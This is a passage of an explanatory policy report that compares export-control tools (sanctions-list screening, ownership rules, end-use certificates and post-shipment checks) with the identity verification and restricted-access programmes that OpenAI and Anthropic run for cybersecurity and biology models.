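If *r* is the proportion of customers who are restricted, *s* the proportion of those that the software catches, and *f* the false-alarm rate, then the share of alerts that are real is *rs* / (*rs* + (1 − *r*)*f*). When *r* is small, at least half the alerts are real only if *f* is no larger than about *rs*. In the example with a million accounts, the software could wrongly flag no more than about one innocent customer in 10,000.

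Better identity data helps less with the five restricted parties that the software missed. The provider could lower its threshold to find them, but this would also flag more legitimate customers. If a lower threshold caught 99 percent of restricted parties and flagged 3 percent of everyone else, the provider would find four more restricted customers and get about 20,000 more false alarms. All of these figures assume that restricted customers sign up under their own names. A passport check makes lying harder, but a customer who presents somebody else's genuine passport will pass.

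Showing a passport is a lot to ask of someone who wants help with a cover letter, and some customers will object on privacy grounds. This makes the option in the third row of the table attractive, but the provider would have to accept that some of the other 80 restricted parties might use the ordinary service.

### Following a chain of owners

Name matching cannot find a listed company behind a subsidiary with a different name. To deal with this, the Treasury has a "50 Percent Rule": if parties on its sanctions list own at least half of a company, it treats that company as listed too.

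Suppose a sanctioned firm, A, owns 50 percent of B, and B owns 50 percent of C. Neither B nor C appears on any list, but the Treasury treats B as restricted because A owns half of it, and C as restricted because B owns half of it. The Treasury looks at each link separately instead of multiplying the shares, which would give A an interest of only 25 percent in C. If there were ten such firms in a chain below A, the last would still be restricted, even though A's interest in it would be less than a tenth of one percent.

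If A instead holds only 49 percent of B and no other sanctioned party has a stake, the rule covers neither B nor C. This is true even if A chooses all of B's managers, because the Treasury's test is based on ownership, not control. The test adds sanctioned parties' holdings together, so B would be restricted if two sanctioned firms each held 25 percent of it.

The law firm Fenwick notes that restrictions from BIS's lists historically did not extend to companies owned by a listed company. If a parent company was on the Entity List but not under Treasury sanctions, an exporter could treat a subsidiary as a separate company, although the connection might still be a red flag.

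The affiliates rule of September 2025 changed that by extending BIS restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned by parties on the Entity List or the Military End-User List, or by certain sanctioned parties. Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025) explains that the rule counted direct and indirect ownership and added together the holdings of several listed owners. JD Supra's *One-Year Suspension of End-User Controls for Affiliates of Listed Entities* says it also covered companies owned by unlisted firms that were themselves subject to the licence requirements. C would therefore have needed a licence because of B, just as it would fall under Treasury sanctions. The rule was milder than those sanctions because an affiliate took on its owner's licence requirements and could still apply to buy.

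The rule took effect immediately, and Fenwick describes the difficulties it creates for businesses that cannot easily get ownership information. An exporter can download the Entity List for free, but no government publishes a list of everything the listed companies own. Public registers in many countries do not name a company's shareholders, and where registers do, owners can use shell firms to hide their identities.

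The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) suspended the whole affiliates rule, including red flag 29, in November 2025 as part of a trade deal between the United States and China. The extended suspension runs through January 10, 2027, so the rule has no effect in early December 2026. An exporter may sell to B and C without a licence if A is only on the Entity List and no other rule requires one. The Treasury's rule has stayed in force, so B and C remain off limits if A is also on the sanctions list. The affiliates rule will return in January unless BIS extends the suspension again or changes the rule.

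Thomson Reuters reports that BIS estimated that suspending the rule for a year would reduce licence applications by about 245. This number is small for a rule that worried so many exporters. Most of the burden was probably in finding out who owned each customer, and some exporters may have dropped doubtful sales rather than apply for a licence.

BIS still uses ownership in other rules. The headquarters test in its November 2026 rule on remote access doesn't require calculating ownership percentages. The rule also uses ownership as a reason to trust some buyers. According to Morrison Foerster, it adds licence requirements for advanced chips going to five countries, including Singapore and Brazil, but exempts qualifying buyers whose ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States if the seller reports the transaction.

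### Identity checks at OpenAI and Anthropic

The two companies already run checks like an exporter's, but not on most ordinary users. OpenAI's *API Organization Verification* describes separate procedures for businesses and individuals, and some products require both. A business gives its legal name, address and accurate information about its activities or intended use of OpenAI. OpenAI may also ask for a tax or registration number and proof that the applicant is authorized to act for the business. It may compare the answers with official records and carry out "compliance or risk screening", but it does not say what that screening involves.

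An individual must photograph an original government ID from a supported country and may also have to take a selfie. Comparing the face with the document makes it harder to use a stolen passport. Each person can now verify only one account or organisation. When OpenAI introduced organisation checks in April 2025, the limit was one organisation every 90 days, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI to introduce IDV screening for organizations* (2025). The current, stricter limit makes it harder to run many accounts, because each one needs another willing person with a valid document.

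Customers who fail verification, including suspicious ones, can keep their existing access to the ordinary service. Verification therefore controls access to particular models and features, much as a control list covers particular goods.

Anthropic began its own identity checks in April 2026. Its *Identity verification on Claude* says that users may be asked to verify their identity when they try to use certain capabilities, or as part of routine integrity and compliance checks. They need a physical photo ID and sometimes a live selfie. An outside company, Persona, collects and holds the images, and Anthropic can view them when needed, for example during an appeal. An organisation must also supply its legal name, address and registration number.

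These documents show that a real person is behind the account and that a named company exists. They do not by themselves show who owns the company, although a checker can use the registration number to look for shareholders in a public register. They also do not show what the customer will do with the model. Humayun Khan could presumably have produced a valid passport and his Islamabad firm's registration papers.

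### Anthropic's ownership and location rules

Anthropic does not offer its models in certain countries, including China and Russia, but companies from those countries had continued to use them through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025 Anthropic responded by barring customers whose ownership puts them under the control of an unsupported country, wherever they operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that Chinese law can compel such companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, whatever their staff would prefer.

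The rule covers companies that are "more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly" by firms with headquarters in unsupported regions. This threshold is slightly higher than the Treasury's, which starts at exactly 50 percent. If a Chinese company owns exactly half of a customer, the customer does not meet Anthropic's threshold, but Anthropic could still refuse it because the percentage is only one example of control. *Anthropic and OpenAI Set Different Rules for AI Model Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) likewise describes the current policy as covering either a majority stake or control.

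A more important difference is that Anthropic's rule does not depend on a list of suspects. It covers the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese toy maker as well as that of a Chinese missile supplier. A provider applying the rule does not have to wait for a government to discover the missile supplier, but the provider will turn away many harmless companies. It also has to trace the owners of businesses that may have strong reasons to hide them. *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, 2026) reports that Ant Group and ByteDance used overseas entities and cloud services to get around the restrictions.

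Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a revised usage policy effective November 12 and referred customers to its separate policy on supported regions. Some Russian media then reported a new ban on employees of Russian companies working abroad, but Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) found that the rule was already in place and that the list of supported countries had not changed since May. The rule applies to anyone physically in an unsupported region, and to companies registered there and their employees, wherever they work.

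The location part of that rule is the easiest to check and probably the easiest to evade. A provider can usually tell which country a customer is connecting from by the internet address, but a customer in Moscow can route the connection through Frankfurt. The address also doesn't show who employs the customer. If a Russian company's employee connects from Berlin, the address correctly indicates Germany, so Anthropic would need other evidence of the employer, such as a work email address or the name on the invoice.

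Nationality is a separate issue from list matches and ownership. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) reports that in October 2026 users with Russian passports complained that Anthropic had blocked their accounts after they completed identity verification. One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026), which notes that Anthropic has not confirmed nationality as the cause. Some users with Chinese passports said they had kept their access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* (2026) reports that another described passing a check on October 31 and losing the account after a second check on November 12.

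Anthropic's published criteria concern location, registration and ownership. A passport is weak evidence of any of them, since millions of Russian and Chinese citizens live and work abroad. Anthropic may have treated the passports as a sign of location, or it may have closed the accounts for unrelated reasons. It had published no totals for checks or closures by November 12, so outsiders cannot tell how often either happens.

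Governments sometimes want to sort people by nationality, as in the rule on releasing technology to foreign researchers. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic disabled them worldwide and called the order disproportionate, according to *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026). The company had started checking identities only two months earlier, and only in some cases. It probably had no quick way to separate American users from foreign ones, because an internet address does not reveal a user's citizenship.

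### Who is missing from a list

Officials add a party to a list after they learn something about it, so a dangerous customer who has never attracted their attention gets the same clean result as a harmless one. In Asher Karni's deal, the supposed end user was a real public hospital, so screening its name would not have flagged the deal. Screening software would also not have matched "CSCC", the name Cadence staff used for their customer, to "National University of Defense Technology" unless the list gave the short name as an alias.

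Publishing a list also warns those on it. A weapons institute that finds itself listed can stop using its own name and buy through a shell firm or a borrowed account. Screening still catches listed parties that use their own names, out of honesty or carelessness, and it forces the rest to find somebody with clean documents, which takes effort and may leave evidence.

The lists also suit some kinds of AI misuse better than others. Governments drew them up mainly to stop weapons programmes, terrorist groups and the targets of sanctions. They may well name a military laboratory that wants help with missile guidance, but they are unlikely to name a student who wants to make a poison or a novice fraudster. A provider worried about such people needs its own records of customers it has banned for misuse. If it verified identities, it could recognise a banned customer who returned with a new email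 address. But unless providers shared their records, someone banned by OpenAI could still pass as a new customer at Anthropic.

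## End-use certificates and written statements of purpose

An exporter that has checked a buyer's name and owners still does not know what the buyer will do with the goods. For many licensed sales, the exporter must get the buyer to state the intended use in writing. An end-use certificate is a signed document that identifies the end user and end use and contains a promise not to divert the item. Anthropic and OpenAI now ask for similar statements from customers who want hacking or biology abilities that the companies normally block.

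### What a buyer signs

The American version is the Statement by Ultimate Consignee and Purchaser. A buyer can complete Form BIS-711 or put the same information on its own letterhead, following the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Supplement No. 3 to Part 748*.

The form first identifies the parties. The ultimate consignee must be the person abroad who will receive the goods for the stated use, so a bank or freight forwarder does not qualify. If another company is buying the goods, it signs too. The consignee describes its business and its relationship with the exporter. It must also name any outsider who helped prepare the form, so there should be a record of any middleman who fills it in for a client.

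The consignee then chooses among five uses. It may keep the goods as equipment for its own manufacturing, build them into a product, resell them unchanged in a named country, re-export them unchanged to named countries, or choose another use, which it must describe fully. If it builds the goods into a product, it must list the product and the countries where it will be sold.

The exporter's licence application lists the goods and their quantity, and BIS-711 has no box for either. One letterhead statement can support every application that the exporter files over the next four years. This saves paperwork for regular customers, but a buyer who signed for a first order of three switches has made no separate promise about a later order of two hundred.

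The buyer also promises not to pass the goods to any country that the exporter has told it the licence does not cover. The buyer may not supply anyone if it has reason to believe the goods will end up somewhere that would violate the statement or US rules. Ticking the re-export box does not give permission to re-export. The exporter must request that permission in the licence application.

The required wording does not include a specific promise about weapons or consent to an inspection. Exporters of nuclear-related items obtain the weapons promise in a separate statement, like the one the Lahore hospital would sign for its spark gaps.

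According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the signer must give an official title, and nobody may correct the statement once it is signed. If it contains a mistake, the buyer must sign a new one. The buyer must also send a new statement promptly if its plans change. The exporter certifies that nobody altered the form after the buyer signed it.

### Who stands behind the signature

Germany's version ties the promise more closely to particular goods. The *End-Use Certificate* (2011) from BAFA, the German export control office, has spaces for the supplier and the goods' description, quantity or weight, and value in euros. The buyer fills in the country where the goods will stay and completes the phrase "will only be used for". If the goods are parts, the buyer states what they will repair or help produce, where it is and who owns it. The buyer also promises not to re-export the goods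 to any third country without BAFA's approval.

A more detailed German model for small arms, *End-Use Certificate (EUC)*, must be on the end user's official letterhead. It has separate spaces for the consignee and the end user, in case they differ. Germany also asks foreign buyers of certain weapons to consent to inspections after delivery.

In both the American form and the 2011 German one, the buyer vouches for itself. BIS accepts a preprinted letterhead, which is easy to fake, but does not treat it as evidence of the signer's identity, the destination or the end use.

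For many exports to China, the United States instead requires the exporter to ask the importer for an End-User Statement issued by China's Ministry of Commerce, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. The requirement covers all computers that need a licence, whatever their value, and one type of licensed camera when worth more than $5,000, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *§ 748.10 People's Republic of China (PRC) End-User Statement*. For most other licensed goods, the threshold is $50,000, which BIS set in the Federal Register's *Revisions and Clarification of Export and Reexport Controls* (2007).

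A ministry's involvement makes it harder for a buyer to invent a company and gives US officials someone to ask if a document looks odd. It is less useful against diversion that the buyer's own government would welcome. A ministry can confirm that a factory exists, but it may not want to reveal that the factory also works for the country's armed forces.

Penalties for lying on an end-use statement are hard to enforce across a border. The signer of the American statement acknowledges that a false statement may lead to imprisonment, a fine or the loss of access to US exports, but American prosecutors can do little to a manager in Islamabad who never travels. Refusing later licences is easier and hurts a company that depends on American parts, but a firm set up for a single purchase doesn't need later licences.

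### What a promise is worth if nobody checks it

Asher Karni dropped his first attempt to buy spark gaps when he learned that he would need a licence and an end-use certificate. He was willing to lie to the next seller, but a signed statement would have gone to officials, who might have called the hospital he claimed to be buying for.

A certificate also commits the buyer to a specific account of how it will use the goods. A buyer that mentions only "industrial work" on the phone can later say it meant almost anything. If it signs a statement that a machine will make airliner parts in Beijing, the machine's discovery in a missile factory elsewhere is evidence of a broken promise. Prosecutors can then try to prove that the statement was false and that the signer knew it, which is usually simpler than reconstructing the buyer's original intent.

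An end-use certificate requires the buyer to name the end user and give an address, so the exporter can screen the name and an official can visit the site. An honest employee may also refuse to sign a false certificate. These benefits disappear if the wording is loose, because nothing discovered later can contradict a promise to use a machine for "general production".

A certificate protects the exporter only while the exporter has no good reason to doubt it, as the Cadence case showed.

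### False certificates and broken promises

One of the best-documented failures involved machine tools that can shape parts for either airliners or military aircraft. In 1994 the American aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas obtained licences to sell used tools to CATIC, a Chinese state aerospace company. CATIC had said the tools would go to a machining centre in Beijing for civil aircraft work. In 1995 McDonnell Douglas learned that six of them were at a factory in Nanchang, more than 800 miles away, that did both military and civilian work. A 1996 report by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, described the diversion.

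Because the certificate stated where the machines would be used, the diversion was easy to recognise once somebody knew where they were, but the certificate could not reveal that they had moved. A visit to Beijing before licensing might have shown officials that the centre was not ready to receive the machines. The legal consequences took much longer, with McDonnell Douglas agreeing to a civil penalty of about $2.1 million in 2001.

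In a later case, some of the paperwork named real customers. MKS Instruments makes pressure transducers, gauges that chip factories use and that can also measure gas pressure in uranium centrifuges. US agents arrested Qiang Hu, a sales manager at its Shanghai subsidiary, in 2012, and he pleaded guilty the next year to conspiring to violate export laws. According to the US Justice Department, the conspirators obtained some licences in the name of a front company. They also used licences BIS had issued for legitimate MKS customers, but delivered the gauges to someone else. A check on one of those customers would have found a genuine business with a real use for the product.

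The clearest examples of forged and corruptly obtained certificates come from the arms trade. United Nations investigators found that more than 200 tonnes of weapons had reached Liberia from Serbia in 2002, despite an arms embargo, under a forged Nigerian certificate. In 2000, Côte d'Ivoire's military ruler had signed a certificate for five million cartridges from Ukraine, and much of that ammunition went on to Liberia. A call to the Nigerian government could have exposed the forgery, but calling the Ivorian ruler's office would only have confirmed the signature, because the ruler, who had the authority to sign, was part of the scheme.

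Stamps and security paper therefore address only some of these failures. They would have made the Nigerian certificate harder to forge, but would not have helped with the machine tools, the gauges or the Ivorian cartridges, because those cases required somebody to find out where the goods went.

### Validated end users

Individual licences and statements may be slow for a company that buys controlled equipment every week. In the same 2007 rule that set the $50,000 threshold, BIS created the Validated End-User programme for China. The US government reviews companies and lists the approved ones in the EAR. Suppliers can then send them specified items without a licence for each shipment, according to the Federal Register notice.

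The reviewers consider whether the company has a record of purely civilian work, whether it has followed US export rules, and whether it will accept on-site reviews. Approval covers particular items at particular sites. Officials do most of the checking at the start, and the company risks losing a valuable status if it cheats.

A good record can go out of date. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was among the first five companies that BIS approved, in October 2007. In December 2020, BIS put SMIC on the Entity List, citing its dealings with China's military industry.

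BIS ended the best-known approvals for a different reason. In August 2025 it announced that it would revoke the authorisations for Samsung's and SK Hynix's chip factories in China and for a plant in Dalian that had belonged to Intel. The revocations took effect on December 31, 2025. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC also lost its authorisation for its Nanjing factory.

BIS described the programme as a loophole that let a few foreign companies bring chipmaking equipment into China without licences, a privilege American-owned factories did not have. It did not accuse the companies of diverting anything. They had passed their reviews, but the government then changed its mind about what factories in China should have. BIS said it intended to license what the existing factories needed to keep running, but not expansion or technology upgrades.

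### Applying for restricted AI abilities

Access to restricted AI models is more like validated end-user status than a certificate for one order, because the provider approves an organisation once and then answers thousands of its requests. The applicant still has to make many of the statements that a buyer makes on a certificate.

Anthropic sells the general version of its most capable model, which has strong safeguards in risky fields, as Fable. Customers can get Mythos, the version for cybersecurity and biology work, only through one of two verification programmes, one for life scientists and one for security teams, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Approval for security work does not loosen the biology safeguards.

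Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* describes three levels of access for security work, each of which includes Mythos models. "Defense Access" is for people who analyse malware, respond to attacks and confirm flaws in software, and individuals can apply for it. "Red Team Access" is for organisations that attack computer systems with permission to find weaknesses, and covers up to 75 users. "Specialized Access" is for tests of critical systems such as power grids, and covers up to 25 users. Anthropic reviews those applications with the US government.

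All applicants verify their identity, describe their security work and explain how they will use the model. For the two higher levels, organisations must also attest to background checks and to several technical protections, such as company-controlled devices. An in-house testing team gives its name, leader and approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance.

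Anthropic prefers evidence it can check without relying on the applicant. A security firm can point to an accreditation or public credit for finding a software flaw. A smaller firm without these needs a business registration at least a year old, public information about its services, two testers with recognised certificates, and a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past year. A LinkedIn profile or screenshot usually isn't enough. Accreditors, business registries and certification bodies partly fill the role that the Chinese ministry fills for importers, but they vouch for an applicant's skill and existence rather than its plans.

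OpenAI relies more on contract terms. On the application form for its cyber programme, a business customer warrants that its answers are "true and correct in all respects" and agrees to report material changes. The person submitting the form confirms their authority to sign for the company. The customer may use the access only for legitimate, defensive and authorised security work by its own staff. It may not share its credentials, and it needs OpenAI's written consent to share or sell the capabilities. According to OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, reviewers may also ask which defensive tasks the applicant wants to support and which workspace it will use.

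OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* requires a research purpose that fits the applicant's institutional mission. The customer may use the programme only for the activities in its approved application. The customer must also have a channel for reporting misconduct and a named person who oversees access, and must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects misuse. OpenAI's *Request access* sets similar conditions for GPT-Rosalind, the company's most capable life sciences model, and requires applicants to show a clear public benefit.

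| Part of a certificate | Nearest equivalent for restricted AI access |
|---|---|
| Names of the parties | A verified organisation and applicant |
| Item | A level of access or a particular model |
| Quantity | Limits on the number of users at Anthropic's two higher levels |
| Place of use | An approved account, workspace or group of users |
| Purpose | A description of the work, plus a list of permitted uses |
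| Promise not to re-export | OpenAI's ban on unapproved sharing or resale; Anthropic's separate approval for serving customers |
| Promise about weapons | Bans on specified harmful uses |
| Consent to inspection | Storage and review of queries, and further documents on request |
| Duty to report changes | An explicit term in OpenAI's contract |
| Penalty for a lie | Loss of access and possible civil claims |

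Much of Anthropic's application is about the customer's own security, an important difference from export control that the table leaves out. A buyer of machine tools does not normally have to show that its factory is secure. An approved account would be worth stealing, and a thief could use it from anywhere without moving any goods. Anthropic limits the damage by making some customers replace their access keys at least every seven days. From December 15, 2026, it will no longer allow long-lived keys at the lowest level.

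Anthropic's rules on resale are stricter than those on Form BIS-711, where a distributor can simply state that it will resell the goods. Anthropic's default approval covers work on the customer's own systems and independent research to find and report flaws in other organisations' software. A security firm that wants to use the model for clients needs a separate approval for each service. Its staff must operate the model and review the results, and the client may not write prompts or see the raw output. Anthropic does not yet accept applications for products that let outside customers prompt the model. These terms largely avoid the problem of the unknown end user, but they also rule out some useful products.

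### One account, many purposes

A stated purpose is harder to check for an AI account than for a machine tool, which stands in one building and usually does one kind of work. Staff at a bank might use one account in a morning to draft a contract, repair a web server and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of a software flaw). If the bank applied for access to "protect our systems", nobody reading its queries could easily tell which ones fell outside that purpose.

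One solution is to attach the approval to part of the account. At Anthropic, a company's administrator assigns the extra access to a workspace or staff role. Under Red Team Access, the administrator can add only people on the team named in the application. A company that also serves customers through Claude has to keep those customers' traffic in a separate workspace. But on the smaller Team plan, the access applies to every user. OpenAI approves specific user accounts and keys, and its *GPT-Rosalind for life sciences research* explains that an organisation's approval determines which workspaces and products it can use.

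These limits control who has access, but an approved user can still turn to an unapproved project. To detect this, the provider needs a statement of purpose specific enough to show when a query falls outside it. Almost any biology question would fit "biomedical research", but a request for help in making a toxin more stable should stand out if the laboratory's application says "designing antibodies against influenza". Scientists often change projects, though, so a laboratory with a narrow approval would have to keep asking for amendments. BIS accepts a similar compromise between precision and paperwork when it lets one statement cover four years of applications.

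A reasonable compromise would be to approve a project for a fixed period, such as six months, and let the customer add related work with a short notice. The provider could reserve detailed review for changes that move the project into a more dangerous field.

A further problem in cybersecurity is that a customer's stated purpose may be accurate while a particular request is illegitimate. A tester asks the same question about breaking into a server whether or not the owner has agreed to the test, so the provider cannot tell from the question whether the tester has permission. Anthropic requires in-house teams to confirm that they get permission, but somebody would have to check this too. Anthropic could ask to see the written authorisation for a small random sample of tests. This would probably be practical, since it already accepts redacted contracts from smaller testing firms.

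A provider needs access to a customer's queries to check the stated purpose against actual use. Anthropic keeps Mythos queries for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, but customers with an exemption from data storage can use the programme internally without leaving those records. Anthropic plans a system that would run automated monitoring on data stored in the customer's own infrastructure. Without records or such monitoring, a provider has little more than the customer's signed statement to rely on.

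### What a private company can do about a lie

Unlike BIS-711, OpenAI's and Anthropic's application terms do not include a threat of prison for false answers. OpenAI treats false or misleading answers as a material breach of contract, along with failure to report that an answer is no longer accurate. It can suspend the customer without a refund, demand more documents or sue. A customer that breaks the cyber terms must also cover OpenAI's costs if a third party brings a claim over the misuse, and the usual limits on the customer's liability do not apply. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that violates its policies.

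These penalties work best against customers with something to lose. A large bank would not want to face a lawsuit or lose a tool its security team uses every day. A shell company with no assets can ignore the threat of damages, and its owner may be in a country where a judgment is hard to enforce. Requiring a year-old registration and qualified staff makes such a company more expensive to set up. But an applicant that Anthropic rejects can reapply after seven days, which is fair to someone who forgot a document but also lets a dishonest applicant learn from the rejection and improve its story.

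Providers can act faster than governments, partly because they do not have to prove that anyone lied. If a customer approved to test its own network attacks someone else's, the provider can close the account the same day. That discretion can also hurt honest customers. A hospital's security team might lose access during an attack because it pasted in malicious code for analysis. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes AI companies as helping to decide which defenders can use the most advanced capabilities. A mistaken closure could therefore leave a firm worse equipped than its competitors and its attackers. A quick appeal to a reviewer who did not make the first decision would reduce that risk.

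Approved customers can also lose access through no fault of their own, as the chip factories in China did. When Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 in June 2026 because of a government order, the customers it had already vetted lost the model too.

A government could increase the legal risk of lying on an application. American law already punishes knowingly false statements to federal agencies, but it is less clear when that would cover a false answer that an applicant gives to a private company and the company passes on to an agency. A legislature could remove the doubt by making it an offence to lie to obtain specified AI capabilities. It would have to define those capabilities clearly enough for applicants to know when the offence applied.

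## Inspecting end users before and after delivery

A signed end-use statement records where the goods should be, but someone has to visit the buyer to check that they are there. BIS calls these visits end-use checks. A pre-license check tests whether the end user is genuine. The visitor can also ask to see the goods during a post-shipment verification.

### The five steps of a check

Suppose the hospital in Lahore has received its three spark gaps and BIS wants to know what became of them. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement* (May 2026) divides the process of checking into targeting, scheduling, inspection, documentation and reporting.

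Export compliance specialists at the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) choose which end users to check by searching shipping records, licence records and intelligence reports for risky goods, buyers and destinations. BIS gives them a new targeting strategy each year, and a supervisor must approve each choice.

To schedule the visit, the specialist notifies the Pakistani government, the hospital or both, and the visiting official arranges a date with the US embassy. This notice gives a dishonest buyer time to prepare.

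An export control officer, a BIS employee stationed abroad, usually makes the inspection. BIS sends special agents from the United States to countries that no officer covers. The officer or agent asks to see the switches, collects evidence such as photographs and shipping papers, and recommends a rating in a trip report.

The specialist then has five days to enter the results in BIS's case management system, and a supervisor decides the final rating. The last step, reporting, depends on that rating:

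| Rating | What it could mean at the hospital | What the specialist should do next |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | The switches are there, in the lithotripters | Nothing |
| Unfavourable | The hospital has passed the switches to somebody else | Add the hospital to a watch list and open an investigative lead |
| Unverified | The hospital refuses entry, or cannot show what happened to the switches | Add the hospital to the watch list and consider it for the Unverified List |

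The watch list is internal. It flags parties for closer scrutiny if they appear in a later licence application.

A favourable rating applies only to the day of the visit, and the hospital could sell the switches a week later. An unverified rating does not prove diversion. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revisions to the Unverified List* (2022) explains that inspectors sometimes cannot find a company at the address on the export papers, or reach it by phone or email. Such a company may be a front, or it may have moved.

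### Getting permission to visit

BIS needs the host government's cooperation to inspect a factory abroad. In China, the authorities must approve each check, which must take place within 180 days of shipment, according to *House 90 Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs*, a summary of a congressional committee's findings. Elsewhere, officers can often check for up to five years after shipment. A Chinese buyer could therefore keep a machine at the declared address for seven months and then move it with little fear of an inspection.

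Matthew Axelrod, who then ran BIS's enforcement arm, told Congress that the Chinese government had not permitted a single end-use check for more than two years before October 2022 (*Statement of Matthew S. Axelrod*, 2023). He had responded with a policy that penalized Chinese companies for the delay.

Under the policy, if the host government does not enable a check within 60 days of BIS's request, BIS may put the company on the Unverified List. If another 60 days pass without a successful check, BIS may move the company to the Entity List, which makes it much harder to buy American goods. For companies already on the Unverified List, the second 60 days began on October 7, 2022, the date of the policy memorandum, according to Akin Gump's *BIS Announces Significant Changes to How It Administers Unverified and Entity Lists*, so they had until early December.

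BIS added 31 Chinese parties to the Unverified List at the same time, including the memory-chip maker Yangtze Memory Technologies. Cooperation improved quickly. Axelrod reported more than 130 completed checks in China in the year after the announcement. In August 2023 BIS took 33 parties off the list after successful checks, 27 of them in China, according to BIS's *Commerce to Remove 33 Parties from the Unverified List* (2023).

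Axelrod credits the policy with this change. The timing supports him, although China also dropped its strict pandemic controls in December 2022, which would have made visits easier anyway. The threat probably worked because Chinese companies that needed American parts had a reason to press their government, which had a reason to protect them.

The new rule did not persuade Russia to cooperate. BIS moved nine Russian companies from the Unverified List to the Entity List because their government would not facilitate timely checks, and LexBlog notes that these were the first listings under the rule. BIS was already refusing to license high-risk goods for Russia, so the Russian government had little to gain by letting inspectors in.

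The policy can punish a company that has done nothing wrong. The Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledges this in the rule, which allows it to list a company because of circumstances outside the company's control. The bureau argues that it cannot prevent diversion by a buyer it cannot check, whoever is to blame.

Germany's inspection scheme, which covers arms rather than dual-use goods generally, gets buyers to consent to inspections early, while they still need the German authorities to approve the sale. Early consent also leaves less room to dispute whether inspections were part of the deal, but the buyer's government could still turn inspectors away years later.

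### The chance of a visit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 end-use checks in 73 countries in fiscal 2025, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Only 54 were pre-license checks, or roughly one for every 560 of the about 30,500 license applications BIS processed in calendar 2025. The other 1,786 checks took place after the goods had left, when an inspector could discover diversion but often could not undo it.

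The numbers for China and Hong Kong come from a second audit, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026), published in June. It compares the post-shipment verifications that BIS approved with all US exports to the two places:

| Fiscal year | Exports | Verifications approved | Verifications per 100,000 exports |
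|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 1,565,597 | 84 | 5.4 |
| 2021 | 2,067,020 | 84 | 4.1 |
| 2022 | 2,023,405 | 62 | 3.1 |
| 2023 | 1,907,162 | 238 | 12.5 |
| 2024 | 1,786,369 | 174 | 9.7 |
| Total | 9,349,553 | 642 | 6.9 |

The jump in 2023 fits Axelrod's account of better cooperation, but even that year's rate was only about one verification for every 8,000 exports.

At such rates, a buyer who diverts goods repeatedly risks a check on each shipment. Let *p* be the chance that BIS selects any one shipment, and *k* the number of shipments the buyer diverts. If BIS chose shipments at random, the buyer would escape a check on one shipment with probability 1 − *p*, and on all of them with probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. The chance of at least one check would therefore be 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

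Over the five years, *p* was 642 divided by 9,349,553, or about 0.0069 percent. A buyer with 1,000 diverted shipments would have faced about a 7 percent chance of at least one check, and a buyer would have needed around 10,000 for that chance to reach one half. Inspectors can also be fooled. If they recognised diversion in only half of their visits, the chance of catching the buyer with 1,000 shipments would fall to about 3 percent.

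BIS does not choose its checks at random, though, and it objects to comparing them with total exports. In its response to the May audit, it pointed out that most US exports fall outside its jurisdiction and that many others, such as farm products, pose little risk. The rate for sensitive goods must be higher than 0.0069 percent, but neither audit gives that rate.

Targeting can greatly change a buyer's chance of being checked. If BIS used all 642 verifications on the most suspicious 1 percent of shipments, each shipment in that group would have about a 0.69 percent chance of a check. A buyer with 100 diverted shipments in the group would have roughly a 50 percent chance of at least one visit, compared with 0.7 percent under random selection. But a buyer whose shipments all looked ordinary would never be visited. Good targeting therefore catches more careless smugglers, though a careful one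 might prefer it to random selection.

Few people are available to make the visits. In fiscal 2022 and 2023, BIS had 11 export control officers abroad and two agents who travelled from the United States. BIS recorded 2,988 checks over those two years. If these 13 people had made every check, each would have averaged about 115 a year.

GAO, the audit agency of Congress, reports in *Export Controls* (2025) that BIS's enforcement arm grew from 171 funded positions in fiscal 2013 to 247 in fiscal 2024, but that BIS had no long-term plan for how many staff it needed. Peters (2026), who now heads export enforcement, told Congress in February that resources were "spread thin", although lawmakers had recently provided more money.

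### Why the results do not measure diversion

The May audit gives results for 676 checks in fiscal 2022 and 2023 that mainly concerned Russia or Belarus. BIS rated 544 favourable, 38 unfavourable and 94 unverified. BIS responded that the nearly 20 percent of checks not rated favourable showed that its visits were effective.

Inspectors found problems, but these results do not show that a fifth of shipments went astray. Only the 38 unfavourable checks, or 5.6 percent, produced signs of a violation. More importantly, specialists had picked the buyers to be checked because something about them looked risky.

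Suppose that buyers divert 100 of 10,000 shipments, or 1 percent. Specialists check the 200 most suspicious and find that 20 were diverted. The failure rate is 10 percent, ten times the true diversion rate. If the specialists became better at choosing shipments to check, the failure rate would rise even though buyers behaved no worse. If smugglers learned to make their orders look ordinary, the failure rate could fall while diversion increased.

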